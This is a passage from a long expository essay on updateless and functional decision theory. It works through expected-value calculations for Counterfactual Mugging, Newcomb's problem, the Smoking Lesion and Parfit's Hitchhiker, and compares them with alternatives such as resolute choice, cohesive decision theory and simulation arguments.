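- **Heads:** run Omega's prediction routine, which tries to work out what S would return on the input "tails". If the routine predicts "pay", add $10,000 to her balance.

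If Omega is 99% accurate, returning "pay" is worth

0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × ($100 + 0.99 × $10,000) = $5,000,

and returning "refuse" is worth

0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × ($100 + 0.01 × $10,000) = $150.

She pays. Both figures are $100 higher than the ones for the same Omega given earlier, because they include her starting balance.

The heads program stays in the sum even after the agent is told that the coin landed tails, because she learns from the input only which question S is answering. Dai treats the list of programs and their weights as a description of what the agent cares about, so she can know that the coin landed tails and still care how the heads program runs. This leaves open whether she has good reason to care about it.

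### Learning without updating

Dai uses an example to argue that an agent can learn without ever changing her probabilities. An urn contains five red balls and five white ones, and someone draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, the agent states a probability that the next ball will be red. Her score is the logarithm of the probability she gave to the colour drawn.

Suppose the first ball was red. The programs in which it was white never run S on the input "red", so her answer to that input makes no difference to them. The programs in which it was red have a total weight of one half, and in 4/9 of them the second ball is red as well. If she answers p, the part of her expected score that depends on this answer is

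½ × [4/9 × log p + 5/9 × log(1 − p)].

This is highest when p is 4/9. Someone who updated in the ordinary way would drop the ½ at the front and reach the same answer. In Dai's sample run, the first two balls are red, and the best answers for the first three draws are 1/2, 4/9 and 3/8.

Updating is therefore a safe shortcut when the agent's response to an observation makes no difference in the worlds that the observation rules out. It isn't safe in Counterfactual Mugging, because the heads program contains Omega's calculation of what the agent would do on tails.

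### Choosing a whole policy

UDT1 chooses an output for one input at a time. Dai had assumed that this would produce the best overall policy, but then found a case in which it doesn't. Omega copies you and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy must choose A or B without communicating. Each gets $10 if they choose differently and nothing otherwise.

Suppose you are copy 1 and follow UDT1. You need to know what your choice implies about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 will choose the same letter, both letters are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 will choose the opposite letter, both are worth $10. You are indifferent either way, so you might as well choose A. But copy 2 reasons the same way and also chooses A.

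In February 2010, as Timelines Wiki records, Dai published an improved version called UDT1.1. The agent sets her input aside and compares complete policies:

| Copy 1 chooses | Copy 2 chooses | Each copy gets |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

Two policies tie for first place. Both copies run the same algorithm, so they break the tie in the same way and settle on the same policy, say the third. Each copy looks at its number only after settling on the policy. Copy 1 chooses A, copy 2 chooses B, and both get $10.

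A suitable choice of M can also repair UDT1. If copy 1 is certain that copy 2 will choose B whatever copy 1 does, and copy 2 is certain that copy 1 will choose A, they coordinate. But a designer who builds in these certainties has already solved the problem for them. When Dai's readers debated this repair, critics objected that the same method could "prove" that the agent makes any choice, including the worst one.

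The trouble can also arise when one policy is better than the others. Suppose that someone tosses a coin, shows the result to a UDT1 agent and offers her a choice of $10 or $20. A simulation determines what she would have chosen had the coin landed the other way, and she gets the money only if the two choices match. If she treats the simulated choice as independent of her own and assigns probability r to it being $20, then taking $20 is worth 20r dollars and taking $10 is worth 10(1 − r). She takes the $10 whenever r is below one third. A UDT1.1 agent compares policies and finds that the best one is to take $20 whichever way the coin lands.

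McAllister's formula for UDT1.1 replaces the single output with a policy, f:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E).

M(f, E) is now the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent implemented policy f. The agent finds the policy with the highest expected utility and looks up what it prescribes for her input. McAllister notes that an agent who remembers this policy never has to calculate expected utility again.

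A comment under *Towards a New Decision Theory* had already come close to this idea. The commenter suggested that an AI should imagine its creator writing a table with the best output for every possible input, and then return the entry for the input it received. This AI pays Omega, because a creator who didn't know how the coin would land would have wanted it to. Another commenter called this "pass the buck" decision theory.

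Yudkowsky distinguishes UDT from a theory like TDT by the problems on which each can fairly be judged. An updateless theory can be judged on any problem in which the agent's payoff depends on how she would behave given any observation, whether or not she receives it. For TDT, the payoff may depend only on how she behaves given the observations she received. Counterfactual Mugging is therefore outside TDT's class, because a person who sees heads is paid according to what she would have done on tails.

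UDT1.1 solves the copying problem only for agents who have the same algorithm and preferences. Dai had hoped that agents with different aims could reach a good and fair outcome by considering the logical connections between their decisions. The copying problem made him doubt this, because those connections weren't enough even for two copies of the same agent that wanted the same thing.

### Three ways to read "if"

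M(f, E) is the probability that E would happen *if* the agent implemented f. The formula leaves this "if" open, and there are at least three ways to read it:

- **Evidential:** the probability of E conditional on learning that her policy is f.
- **Causal:** the probability of E if something set her policy to f, holding fixed whatever this would not cause.
- **Logical:** the probability of E if her decision algorithm returned f, allowing for changes wherever the world depends on what that algorithm returns.

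An agent can be updateless on any of these readings, since she can use her prior probabilities in all three.

In Newcomb's problem she observes nothing that bears on the prediction, so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. The evidential and logical readings give the same expected payoffs as EDT and FDT, $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. On the causal reading, the money is already in place, so she takes both boxes, as a CDT agent does.

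In Counterfactual Mugging, the evidential and logical readings give paying an expected value of $4,900 and refusing an expected value of $50. On the causal reading, the answer depends on whether the agent chooses her policy before or after Omega examines her. If she chooses afterwards, her policy can't cause Omega's forecast. Where k is the probability that Omega has forecast payment, paying is worth 5,000k − 50 dollars and refusing is worth 5,000k dollars, so she refuses, even though she still gives heads a probability of one half. If she chose before Omega examined her, her choice would cause the forecast and she would choose to pay.

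The Smoking Lesion is where the evidential and logical readings come apart. Suppose that half the population has the lesion. On the causal and logical readings, the agent's policy makes no difference to whether she has it. Smoking is worth

0.5 × $10,000 + 0.5 × $990,000 + $1,000 = $501,000,

and abstaining is worth $500,000, so she smokes.

On the evidential reading, her answer depends on how the lesion works. If everyone with the lesion adopts a policy of smoking and nobody else does, smoking is worth $11,000 and abstaining is worth $990,000. She abstains, as a plain EDT agent would. Being updateless makes no difference here because she has no observation to disregard.

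But suppose the lesion works only through a craving she can feel, as in the earlier population of 1,000, half of whom had the craving. The craving is then one of her possible observations, and her policy can prescribe one act if she feels it and another if she doesn't. The lesion affects which observation she receives but not which policy she adopts, so no policy is evidence that she has the lesion.

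| Policy | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Always smoke | $501,000 |
| Smoke only with the craving | $500,500 |
| Smoke only without the craving | $500,500 |
| Never smoke | $500,000 |

She smokes. This reasoning is the tickle defence applied at an earlier stage, and it has the same limits. It fails if the lesion changes how people choose their policies, as in Neal's story, and it fails for Demski's robots, which can't observe what they value.

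| Reading of M | Newcomb's problem | Smoking Lesion | Counterfactual Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | One box | Smoke only if her policy isn't evidence of the lesion | Pay |
| Causal, with the forecast already made | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| Logical | One box | Smoke | Pay |

Only the logical reading gives all three answers the search aims at without an extra assumption about the lesion. But it relies on a judgment about what depends on the agent's algorithm. A program for the Smoking Lesion would first pick at random whether the agent has the lesion, then run S to find out whether she smokes, and then use the lesion alone to determine whether she gets cancer. If S returns "smoke", the lesion doesn't change, because whoever wrote the program has already decided that it doesn't depend on S. This is the same judgment as leaving an arrow out of an FDT agent's graph.

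An early critic objected that a suitably written program already assumes an answer to the question UDT is meant to settle, which is what depends on the decision. The reply was that the program is part of the problem's description, and that a story is just as hard to interpret in English as in code. This is fair as a defence of the algorithm, but it leaves an agent in the real world to work out which program she is in.

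According to Soares, Dai doesn't endorse FDT's use of graphs and hopes for something closer to the evidential reading, in which the agent conditions on what her algorithm returns while still uncertain about logical facts. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a similar evidential version of FDT but don't adopt it, because nobody has formally defined probability conditional on a false statement of logic, such as that an algorithm returned something it didn't.

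### How an FDT agent responds to what she sees

FDT agents pay Omega too. An FDT agent's graph has a separate node for the output of her decision procedure given each observation she might receive. When she sees tails, she intervenes on the node for tails but doesn't condition on tails, so she still assigns heads and tails their original probabilities.

In the formulas given earlier, CDT conditions on "observation = tails", while "tails" appears in FDT's formula only in the name of the node, FDT(P, G, tails).

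In Counterfactual Mugging, this node has one arrow to her act on tails and another to Omega's forecast. The coin determines which of the two affects her balance. She still treats heads and tails as equally likely, so she pays, because setting the node to "pay" averages $4,900 and setting it to "refuse" averages $50.

| Agent | Probability of heads she uses after seeing tails | Value of paying | Value of refusing | Choice |
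|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| CDT | 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| TDT | 0 | −$100 | $0 | Refuse |
| UDT1.1, causal reading | 0.5 | $5,000k − $50 | $5,000k | Refuse |
| UDT1.1, evidential or logical reading | 0.5 | $4,900 | $50 | Pay |
| FDT | 0.5 | $4,900 | $50 | Pay |

An agent therefore pays only if she still counts the heads outcome after seeing tails and lets Omega's forecast vary with her choice. A TDT agent lets the forecast vary but stops counting heads once she sees tails. An updateless causal agent still counts heads but treats the forecast as fixed.

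As written, the FDT formula selects a response to one observation at a time, as UDT1 does. Two FDT agents who followed it literally would presumably have the same trouble with Dai's copying problem. Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version that chooses among policies, but that the difference matters only in certain dilemmas with several agents.

### When both boxes are transparent

The method has a stranger consequence in Drescher's transparent version of Newcomb's problem. A 99% accurate predictor filled box B if and only if it predicted that the agent would take only box B on seeing both boxes full. The agent sees that both boxes are full.

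EDT agents take both boxes, as described earlier. So do CDT agents, and both nearly always find box B empty.

An FDT agent intervenes on the node for her procedure's output given a full box. She also needs to consider what she would do if box B were empty. Let q be the probability that she would then take both boxes and collect $1,000.

Suppose she sets the node to "one box". With probability 0.99 the predictor is right, box B is full and she gets $1,000,000. With probability 0.01 it is wrong, box B is empty and she gets an average of $1,000 × q. Her expected winnings are

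0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 × q = $990,000 + $10q.

Now suppose she sets it to "both boxes". With probability 0.01 the predictor is wrong and she gets $1,001,000. With probability 0.99 it is right, box B is empty and she gets an average of $1,000 × q. Her expected winnings are

0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 × q = $10,010 + $990q.

(Yudkowsky and Soares misprint the $10,010.) One-boxing is better for every value of q, so she leaves the $1,000 behind. A UDT1.1 agent on the logical reading does the same, but chooses her response to an empty box at the same time:

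| If box B is full | If box B is empty | Expected winnings |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take one box | Take one box | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take one box | $10,010 |

The FDT agent can see the million dollars while she does this calculation. Yet when she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably have found box B empty. Yudkowsky and Soares explain that she regards her current reasoning as the procedure that runs when she sees a full box. If that procedure led to two-boxing, the predictor would probably have foreseen it and left box B empty.

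They accept that most people think it rational to take both boxes. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz defends that view, arguing that two-boxing guarantees $1,000 more, even though one-boxers usually end up far richer.

One of Yudkowsky and Soares's arguments for one-boxing concerns the value of information. Economists usually hold that a rational agent should never expect to be worse off for learning something, but an EDT agent would pay not to see inside box B. If she could arrange a blindfold before the forecast, and the predictor knew about it, she would face the original Newcomb's problem, in which she takes one box and expects $990,000. Without the blindfold she expects $11,000, so she would pay up to $979,000 for it. An FDT agent has no reason to pay, because she one-boxes whether or not she can see the money.

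### Parfit's Hitchhiker

Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that people who would two-box here give the opposite answer to an equivalent problem. In Parfit's Hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, an agent is dying in the desert. A driver offers to take her to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 from a cash machine there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left in the desert would be as bad for the agent as losing $1,000,000. Should she pay once she is safely in the city?

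CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay because they are already in the city, and paying would just leave them $1,000 poorer. If they can foresee this in the desert, they can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there.

Assume that the driver is equally accurate about people who will pay and people who won't. An FDT agent then compares

0.99 × (−$1,000) + 0.01 × (−$1,000,000) = −$10,990

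for paying with

0.01 × $0 + 0.99 × (−$1,000,000) = −$990,000

for refusing. She pays, and the driver nearly always rescues her.

Each outcome here matches one in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, assuming the agent there takes both boxes when she finds box B empty.

| Parfit's Hitchhiker | Value | Transparent boxes | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the city and pays | −$1,000 | Box B full, takes one | $1,000,000 |
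| Reaches the city and refuses | $0 | Box B full, takes both | $1,001,000 |
| Left in the desert | −$1,000,000 | Box B empty, takes both | $1,000 |

Every figure on the right is $1,001,000 higher than the matching figure on the left. Adding the same amount to every outcome can't change which choice is better, so expected utility gives no reason to treat the two problems differently.

Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that people focus on the $1,000 left in the box in one story and on death in the desert in the other. In the second, refusing to pay also means betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. However, the moral difference may be more than framing. Even a CDT agent pays the driver if she values keeping her word at more than $1,000. The problems are equivalent only if she cares about nothing except the money and her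 life.

According to Timelines Wiki, Daniel Hintze compared CDT, EDT, TDT and UDT1.1 in an April 2014 paper, *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. He used Parfit's Hitchhiker and the "curious benefactor", which the timeline tentatively equates with Counterfactual Mugging. TDT and UDT1.1 pay the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, while CDT and EDT don't. If the curious benefactor is Counterfactual Mugging, it also separates UDT1.1, which pays, from TDT, which doesn't.

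The two problems also differ in what happens to people who pay, even if the driver and Omega never make a mistake. Only people who would pay the driver would reach the city, and everyone who paid would be alive because she was someone who would pay. But half of the people who would pay Omega would see the coin land tails, hand over $100 and get nothing in return.

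## Can the same answers be reached without a new decision theory?

CDT and EDT agents refuse to pay Omega because they decide after hearing that the coin landed tails. Before the toss, both would want to be agents who pay, since payers average $4,950. So it might be enough for the agent to apply one of the standard theories earlier. One could also argue that an agent facing a very good predictor can't be sure she isn't a simulation the predictor is running, which changes what CDT recommends.

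### Planning everything in advance

Joshua von Korff, then a physics graduate student at Berkeley, worked out an early version of the first idea. According to Kenny Easwaran's blog post of May 2007, von Korff wanted to take one box and smoke, and looked for a procedure that recommended both. His agent makes all her future decisions now by picking the plan with the highest expected utility given her current beliefs, and then sticks to it.

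Von Korff also described a case that anticipates Counterfactual Mugging by almost two years. Each day, a traveller in ancient Greece meets either a beggar or a god. She can give a beggar a penny. A god gives her a gold coin, but only if she would have given a penny had she met a beggar instead. If she is equally likely to meet either, and a gold coin is worth G pennies, then a plan of giving is worth an average of

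0.5 × G − 0.5 × 1

pennies a day. She should plan to give as long as a gold coin is worth more than a penny.

Easwaran thought that a selfish traveller who meets a beggar should keep her penny, because only a counterpart of hers who met a god would get the gold. Von Korff replied that if this were the only way to get food, everyone would see that generous people did well, and generosity would spread. The reply suits Von Korff's daily game better than Nesov's, because someone who gives every day will soon meet a god and collect her gold, while someone who pays Omega once on tails never gets anything back.

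The procedure's result depends on when the agent makes her plan. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines her on Monday and she chooses between the boxes on Wednesday. If she follows CDT and makes her plan on Sunday, the plan can influence the prediction, so she plans to take one box. If she makes it on Tuesday, the money is already in place, so she plans to take both, and her determination to stick to her plan makes her more certain to take both.

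An agent who plans by EDT would choose one box on either day, but she would do that without a plan too. Planning doesn't guarantee that she smokes, because her choice of plan may itself be evidence that she has the lesion. A causal planner smokes no matter when she makes her plan. She pays Omega only if she planned to before Omega examined her. In Nesov's version she hears of the game after the coin has landed, so she would need an earlier plan general enough to cover games she had never heard of.

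Many one-boxers seem to be thinking about the value of commitment. When Schwarz taught Newcomb's problem to undergraduates, the one-boxers argued that committing to one box makes it likely that the million is there. Few of them were evidentialists, and many agreed, after some discussion, that the argument also supports one-boxing when both boxes are transparent. Schwarz accepts the argument for people who can commit themselves before the forecast. For everyone else, the argument would have to show that we should all bind ourselves to one-boxing now, in case we ever meet such a predictor.

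Schwarz's demon who rewards two-boxers is an objection to this general commitment. A reader replied that such demons are rare, whereas people decide every day whether to trust us by judging our character, so being disposed to give up some money usually leaves us better off. In another comment, a reader questioned how much this supports a new theory. Real people care about integrity, their reputation and each other, and those concerns can give them ordinary reasons to be trustworthy.

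### Keeping to a plan

The agent also has to stick to her plan when she would rather drop it. Once the coin lands tails, the theory that led her to plan on paying recommends keeping the $100.

According to Parfit (2001), David Gauthier originally held that if we acquire a disposition because we reasonably believe it will make our lives go better, it is rational to act on it. On this view, someone who before the coin toss had made herself disposed to pay the mugger could rationally pay. Parfit disagrees. He argues that it could be in our interests to be disposed to carry out our threats, and rational to acquire that disposition, but still irrational to act on it.

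Gauthier's *Assure and Threaten* (1994) defends a more restrictive view, which MacIntosh (2022) sets out as a list of principles. One is that it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect that doing so will leave your life worse than if you had never formed it. Another is that it is rational to intend something only if you can expect doing it to be rational.

These principles support paying the driver in Parfit's Hitchhiker, because an agent who pays is $1,000 poorer but alive. In Newcomb's problem, they support taking one box if the agent formed the intention to do so before the predictor examined her. She gives up $1,000, but without that intention she would probably have found box B empty. In the Smoking Lesion, an intention to give up smoking would do nothing for her health, so she smokes.

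Counterfactual Mugging is different because Gauthier's principles tell the agent to refuse. If she pays after the coin lands tails, she is $100 worse off than if she had never intended to pay. She can foresee before the toss that she would refuse, so she can't rationally intend to pay. A good predictor will see that she wouldn't pay, so she gets nothing if the coin lands heads.

In Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, an agent who has settled on the best plan carries it out, even if she would choose differently when starting afresh. *Constrained Maximization and Resolute Choice* (McClennen 2009) discusses this theory alongside Gauthier's claim that it can be rational to be disposed to follow a fair cooperative scheme instead of maximising one's own utility. A resolute agent who planned before the coin toss to pay Omega on tails will do so. But if she first hears of the game after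 the coin has landed, she has no earlier plan to carry out.

### Doing what you would have bound yourself to do

Some defenders of the standard theories think that an agent who can't keep to a plan is unlucky, not irrational. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne argued for this in 2004 using a story in which Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces and offers them to Eve one by one. The first piece is half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. Eating the whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, however, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Whatever she does about the other pieces, taking any given piece makes her slightly better off, so she takes them all and ends up with 1 − 10 = −9. If she could bind herself in advance, she would take some finite number of pieces and stay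 in Eden. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne conclude that the fault lies in her inability to bind herself, not in her decision theory.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, examines what follows if we excuse a theory whenever binding would have prevented the bad result. He distinguishes two kinds of binding. In the first, an agent has extra options that take her straight to the outcome of a chosen plan. In the second, she has the willpower to carry out any plan she makes. Only the first helps a follower of CDT or EDT. Willpower doesn't help because she would have carried out a plan that agrees with her theory anyway, and she can't carry out one that conflicts with it while still following the theory.

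The excuse helps EDT more than CDT. Before seeing into the transparent boxes, an EDT agent would bind herself to take only one, and would usually find the million. Binding herself also helps her in a baseball example from Arntzenius. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each of ten games against the Red Sox. A bet on the Yankees wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

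An EDT agent prefers the Red Sox whether she hears that she will win or that she will lose, because winning $2 is better than winning $1 and losing $1 is better than losing $2. She backs them every time and expects to lose $7 over the series. A CDT agent ignores the predictor, backs the Yankees and expects to win $7. An EDT agent who could commit herself before hearing the predictions would also back the Yankees.

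But precommitment can't help a CDT agent if Newcomb's predictor made its forecast before she was born. No commitment she makes can affect that forecast, so she takes both boxes and usually gets $1,000.

Meacham rejects the excuse in any case, because a problem in which Eve can bind herself is different from the one she faces, and doing well in the first doesn't make up for doing badly in the second. He agrees that we shouldn't blame a theory for a result that no rule could avoid without binding. But a rule can avoid these results by requiring the agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do.

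Meacham calls his version cohesive decision theory. It compares comprehensive strategies, which specify an act for every combination of beliefs, values and options the agent might have. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) × iu(w),

where the sum runs over all possible worlds *w*. Here *ic* gives the agent's initial probability of each world on the supposition that she follows S, and *iu* gives the initial utility of that world. She finds the best strategy and performs the act it selects for her present situation. Reading the supposition causally or evidentially gives two versions of the theory.

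The cohesive agent's decision rule is very close to UDT1.1, which Dai published the same year. Unlike a resolute agent, a cohesive agent doesn't need a prior plan, so she can pay even if she first hears of the game when Omega asks for the money.

| Rule | She planned before the toss to pay | She first hears of the game after tails |
|---|---|---|
| CDT or EDT, applied afresh | Refuse | Refuse |
| Gauthier's 1994 principles | Refuse | Refuse |
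| Resolute choice | Pay | Refuse |
| Cohesive decision theory, evidential version | Pay | Pay |

The evidential version also recommends taking one box. Like updateless EDT, it has the limitation that its advice on smoking depends on whether the agent's strategy is evidence that she has the lesion. The causal version always recommends smoking, but it would presumably recommend taking both boxes when the forecast predates the agent's birth, because her strategy could not affect the forecast.

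For the initial probabilities, Meacham prefers ur-priors, the probabilities a person ought to have if she had no evidence, because using the first beliefs she ever had seems arbitrary. When critics ask why she should follow these instead of her current beliefs, he answers that they beg the question if they assume that rational agents must maximise expected utility by their current beliefs. He adds that we should judge the theory by whether its recommendations seem right, but this is little help with Counterfactual Mugging, because people disagree about which recommendation is right.

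Some of the theory's other recommendations look odd. Suppose an alcoholic enjoys the atmosphere in a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes there. Under EDT, she should stay at home. The best strategy is to go and not drink, so under cohesive decision theory she should go, even though she expects to drink once she is there.

Meacham's rule, cohesive decision theory, can make an unprepared agent pay, but only because it replaces the standard theories, CDT and EDT. It drops their requirement that she choose the best act by her current beliefs.

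### Spohn's causal argument for one box

The philosopher Wolfgang Spohn tries to derive one-boxing from CDT itself. He had been a self-described "fervent defender" of two-boxing since 1978, but in his 2012 article *Reversing 30 years of discussion*, he argues that causal theorists should take one box and drink the toxin in the toxin puzzle.

An ordinary causal graph for Newcomb's problem shows the agent's act and its effects but not what causes the act. Spohn adds her decision situation, meaning her beliefs, desires and intentions, as the cause. He calls the result a reflexive model because the agent uses it to reason about how she comes to act. If the predictor bases its forecast on the same state of mind, her decision situation causes the forecast too. She can then compare being in a state that leads to one-boxing with being in a state that leads to two-boxing, and if the predictor is accurate,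 the first is worth far more.

Spohn's graph and Yudkowsky's each have one node that influences both the act and the forecast. Yudkowsky's node stands for the output of a computation and has no date. Spohn's stands for the agent's state of mind at a particular time, and its arrows are ordinary causal ones, so that state of mind must come before the forecast. In *Dependency Equilibria*, Spohn acknowledges that his argument owes much to resolute choice, which he wants to bring within CDT.

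This seems to exclude anyone who first hears of the problem after the forecast. According to Neal, Spohn answers that such a person has in effect already decided, because thinking about the question only reveals the view she held all along. Neal objects that people can reconsider an opinion and come to a quite different one.

The reflexive model also recommends smoking, since the lesion may affect what the agent wants but her wants don't cause the lesion. In Counterfactual Mugging, her state of mind can influence Omega's forecast, but the model still needs a rule for which probabilities to use. It recommends paying if she uses the probabilities she had before the toss, and keeping the $100 if she updates on tails.

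### Cooperating with your past self

Another proposal keeps CDT or EDT as the theory of rational choice and treats updateless reasoning as a separate matter of honoring one's earlier commitments. The agent makes one general commitment to do whatever it would have been good to commit to beforehand. When Omega asks for $100, she can admit that paying won't benefit her and pay anyway, much as someone keeps a promise that has become inconvenient.

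This gives all three target answers if she made the commitment early enough. Committing to taking one box and to paying Omega would have been good, while committing to giving up smoking would have been pointless. This also explains why someone who pays might feel reluctant. She doesn't have to believe that handing over the money is in her interests, or that she is changing the past.

It is hard to get a CDT agent to make a commitment this broad. Suppose a predictor examined her in March, she considers making the commitment in April, and she faces the boxes in May. The commitment can't affect the March forecast, so by CDT's standards she should make an exception for that forecast and take both boxes. An advocate can reply that nobody has been forecasting real people accurately enough for such exceptions to matter. That may be true, but the predictors in the thought experiments are accurate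 enough.

The agent also has to work out what it "would have been good" to commit to, which again requires a causal, evidential or logical reading of "if". Whether people can keep such a commitment is partly a question for psychology. Some supporters of the updateless theories also dislike the proposal because it implies that paying isn't rational, and they want to show that it is.

### When the agent doubts the causal story

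Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, suggest that people take one box because they aren't certain that their choice has no effect on its contents. If the predictor also worked as a stage magician and someone were thumping around under the stage, it would be foolish to stake $1 million on an assurance that the contents could no longer change. Schmidtz and Wright would take both boxes if they were sure that their choice had no influence, but any doubt about this would give them reason to take only one.

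CDT can recommend one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if the agent thinks there is a small chance that her choice affects what is in the box. Suppose she gives probability *c* to the hypothesis that taking one box somehow puts the million in it, and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that her choice has no effect. One-boxing then gains her an expected c × $1,000,000 and costs her $1,000, so CDT recommends it whenever *c* is above 0.001.

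But the same amount of doubt would stop her from smoking. If she thinks the probability that smoking causes cancer is above 0.001, the expected harm outweighs the $1,000 of pleasure. Schmidtz and Wright agree that she shouldn't smoke if she is unsure. To one-box and smoke on these grounds, she would have to doubt what she has been told about the predictor but trust what she has been told about the lesion.

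### What a realistic predictor would look like

Neal keeps CDT and applies it to detailed descriptions of how the predictor might work. His realistic predictor sorts people into categories and predicts that each person will make whichever choice has been more common in their category.

It is easy to describe such a predictor badly. In a genuine Newcomb's problem, the contestant mustn't know which way people in her category usually choose. Neal discusses a story that fails this condition, in which an oracle called Cassandra asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can work out that box B is empty before she chooses. Her choice gives her no further evidence, so her situation is the same as if the boxes were transparent.

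Neal's example is a town settled by Norwegians and Italians. The two groups differ in what they eat, which church they attend and which books they have read, and some of these differences may affect how they approach Newcomb's problem. The predictor might use church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. The agent doesn't know which, but she knows that the forecasts are right 80% of the time, so EDT recommends taking one box.

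Neal recommends taking both boxes. He thinks an agent who knew exactly how her background connected her choice to the prediction would see that taking both was better, just as smoking is better for someone who knows whether she has the lesion. This is true however the connection works, so she doesn't need to know how it actually works. Neal suspects one-boxing appeals to people partly because there are too many possible connections to picture.

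Ahmed rejects this kind of argument. The agent's choice is evidence about what is in the box before she learns about the connection, but not afterwards. He sees nothing wrong with choosing differently in the two situations, and thinks assuming otherwise begs the question against EDT.

An FDT agent might agree with Neal. If the predictor uses only bowling scores, her decision procedure doesn't affect the forecast, much as in the eye-colour case. But the predictor learned what bowling scores indicate by watching other people choose. If many of them reasoned as she does, the forecast may depend partly on the procedure they share, and Yudkowsky and Soares give no method for deciding how much.

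### The participant who might be a simulation

Sorting people into categories gives a predictor only limited accuracy, because someone's choice might depend on which memory happens to surface or whether her pencil breaks during a calculation. Neal therefore thinks that 99.99% accuracy would require the conscious simulation described earlier. The predictor would have to scan her brain and simulate the room around her. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy, and Neal doubts that even a good enough one is possible for everybody.

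Suppose that the predictor manages it anyway. The agent thinks she is equally likely to be the real participant or the simulated one, and either way she wants the real participant to have the money. If she is real, taking one box instead of two costs $1,000. If she is simulated, taking one box causes the predictor to put $1,000,000 in box B. The expected causal gain from taking one box is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

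CDT recommends one-boxing if the agent thinks there is more than about a 0.1% chance that she is the predictor's simulation, because the possible million then outweighs the $1,000. Under EDT, the advantage of one-boxing is $999,000 × R, where R is the predictor's accuracy. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the advantage under CDT for an agent who thinks she is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. The advantage is larger under EDT because her choice is also evidence of what the other version of her does.

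A less reliable predictor might run three simulations and predict the majority's choice. Neal calculates that the best plan for all four versions of the agent, three simulated and one real, is to take one box with a probability of about 0.99983. The real participant then averages eight cents more than $1,000,000. The gain is trivial, but it shows that the versions need not all make the same choice.

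The calculation also shows a problem that Neal doesn't discuss. If a CDT agent is sure that the other three versions will take both boxes, she can't change the majority by herself, so she takes both as well, and everyone reasoning this way gets $1,000. A CDT agent therefore one-boxes against this predictor only if she starts out with enough confidence in her other versions.

The argument also depends on what a simulated agent cares about. If she cares only about herself, she has nothing to gain from either choice, since the predictor will presumably switch her off soon afterwards. She should then choose as if she were real, and CDT recommends taking both boxes. Neal finds such selfishness bizarre and doubts that it is coherent. The simulation thinks almost exactly as the real participant does, and a person who refuses to identify with someone that similar has as little reason to care about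 her own future self.

A two-boxer can reply that Newcomb's problem has always been about a selfish agent. Neal himself stipulates that the agent has no wish to affect what other participants receive. The reply therefore depends on whether the real participant counts as another person or as the agent herself.

Finally, the predictor might be accurate without creating a conscious being. Neal says that if a detailed simulation had no experiences, an agent who knew that she was conscious would know that she was not the simulation. Neal would then treat the prediction like one based on categories and take both boxes.

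### Would a causal theorist pay the mugger?

Neal doesn't apply this argument to Counterfactual Mugging, but it also works there if Omega predicts by simulation. Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* says only that Omega can compute what you would have done, and doesn't specify how.

Suppose Omega simulates the agent only when the coin lands heads, to find out whether she would have paid on tails. The simulated agent must hear that the coin landed tails. So when the agent hears "tails", she may be the real person after tails or the simulation after heads. If she considers these equally likely and cares about the real person's money, paying is worth $4,950, the same as before the toss. Under CDT, she should pay, and this holds as long as she has at least about a 1% chance of being the simulation.

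Omega might instead run the simulation before the toss, whether the coin then lands heads or tails. The agent could then be a simulation followed by heads, a simulation followed by tails, or the real person after tails. Paying earns $10,000 in the first case, makes no difference in the second and costs $100 in the third. The expected gain from paying is $3,300 if she gives each case a probability of one third, and $4,975 if she gives the first one half and the others a quarter each, so she pays either way.

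In the Smoking Lesion, nobody is simulating her, so CDT still tells her to smoke. The simulation argument can thus produce all three target answers without changing the theory, but only for one kind of predictor:

| How the predictor works | Newcomb's problem | Smoking Lesion | Counterfactual Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conscious simulation that cares about the real agent | One box | Smoke | Pay |
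| Conscious simulation that cares only about itself | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse |
| No conscious simulation | Two boxes | Smoke | Refuse |

The first row also assumes that Newcomb's problem involves a single simulation, and that Omega would tell a simulated person that the coin landed tails when it landed heads. Nesov describes Omega as absolutely honest. If that honesty extends to simulations, anyone who hears "tails" can be certain that the coin landed tails, and a CDT agent keeps her $100.

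She pays in the other cases only because she isn't sure how the coin landed, whereas a UDT1.1 agent on the logical reading pays even when it is sure.

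## Is it rational to pay after the coin has landed?

Payers and refusers can agree that being a payer has an expected value of $4,950 before the toss and that paying after tails just costs $100. They disagree about which calculation should guide the agent once she knows that the coin landed tails. An updateless agent still uses the first calculation and pays, which her critics think is a waste of $100.

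### The deal she would have accepted

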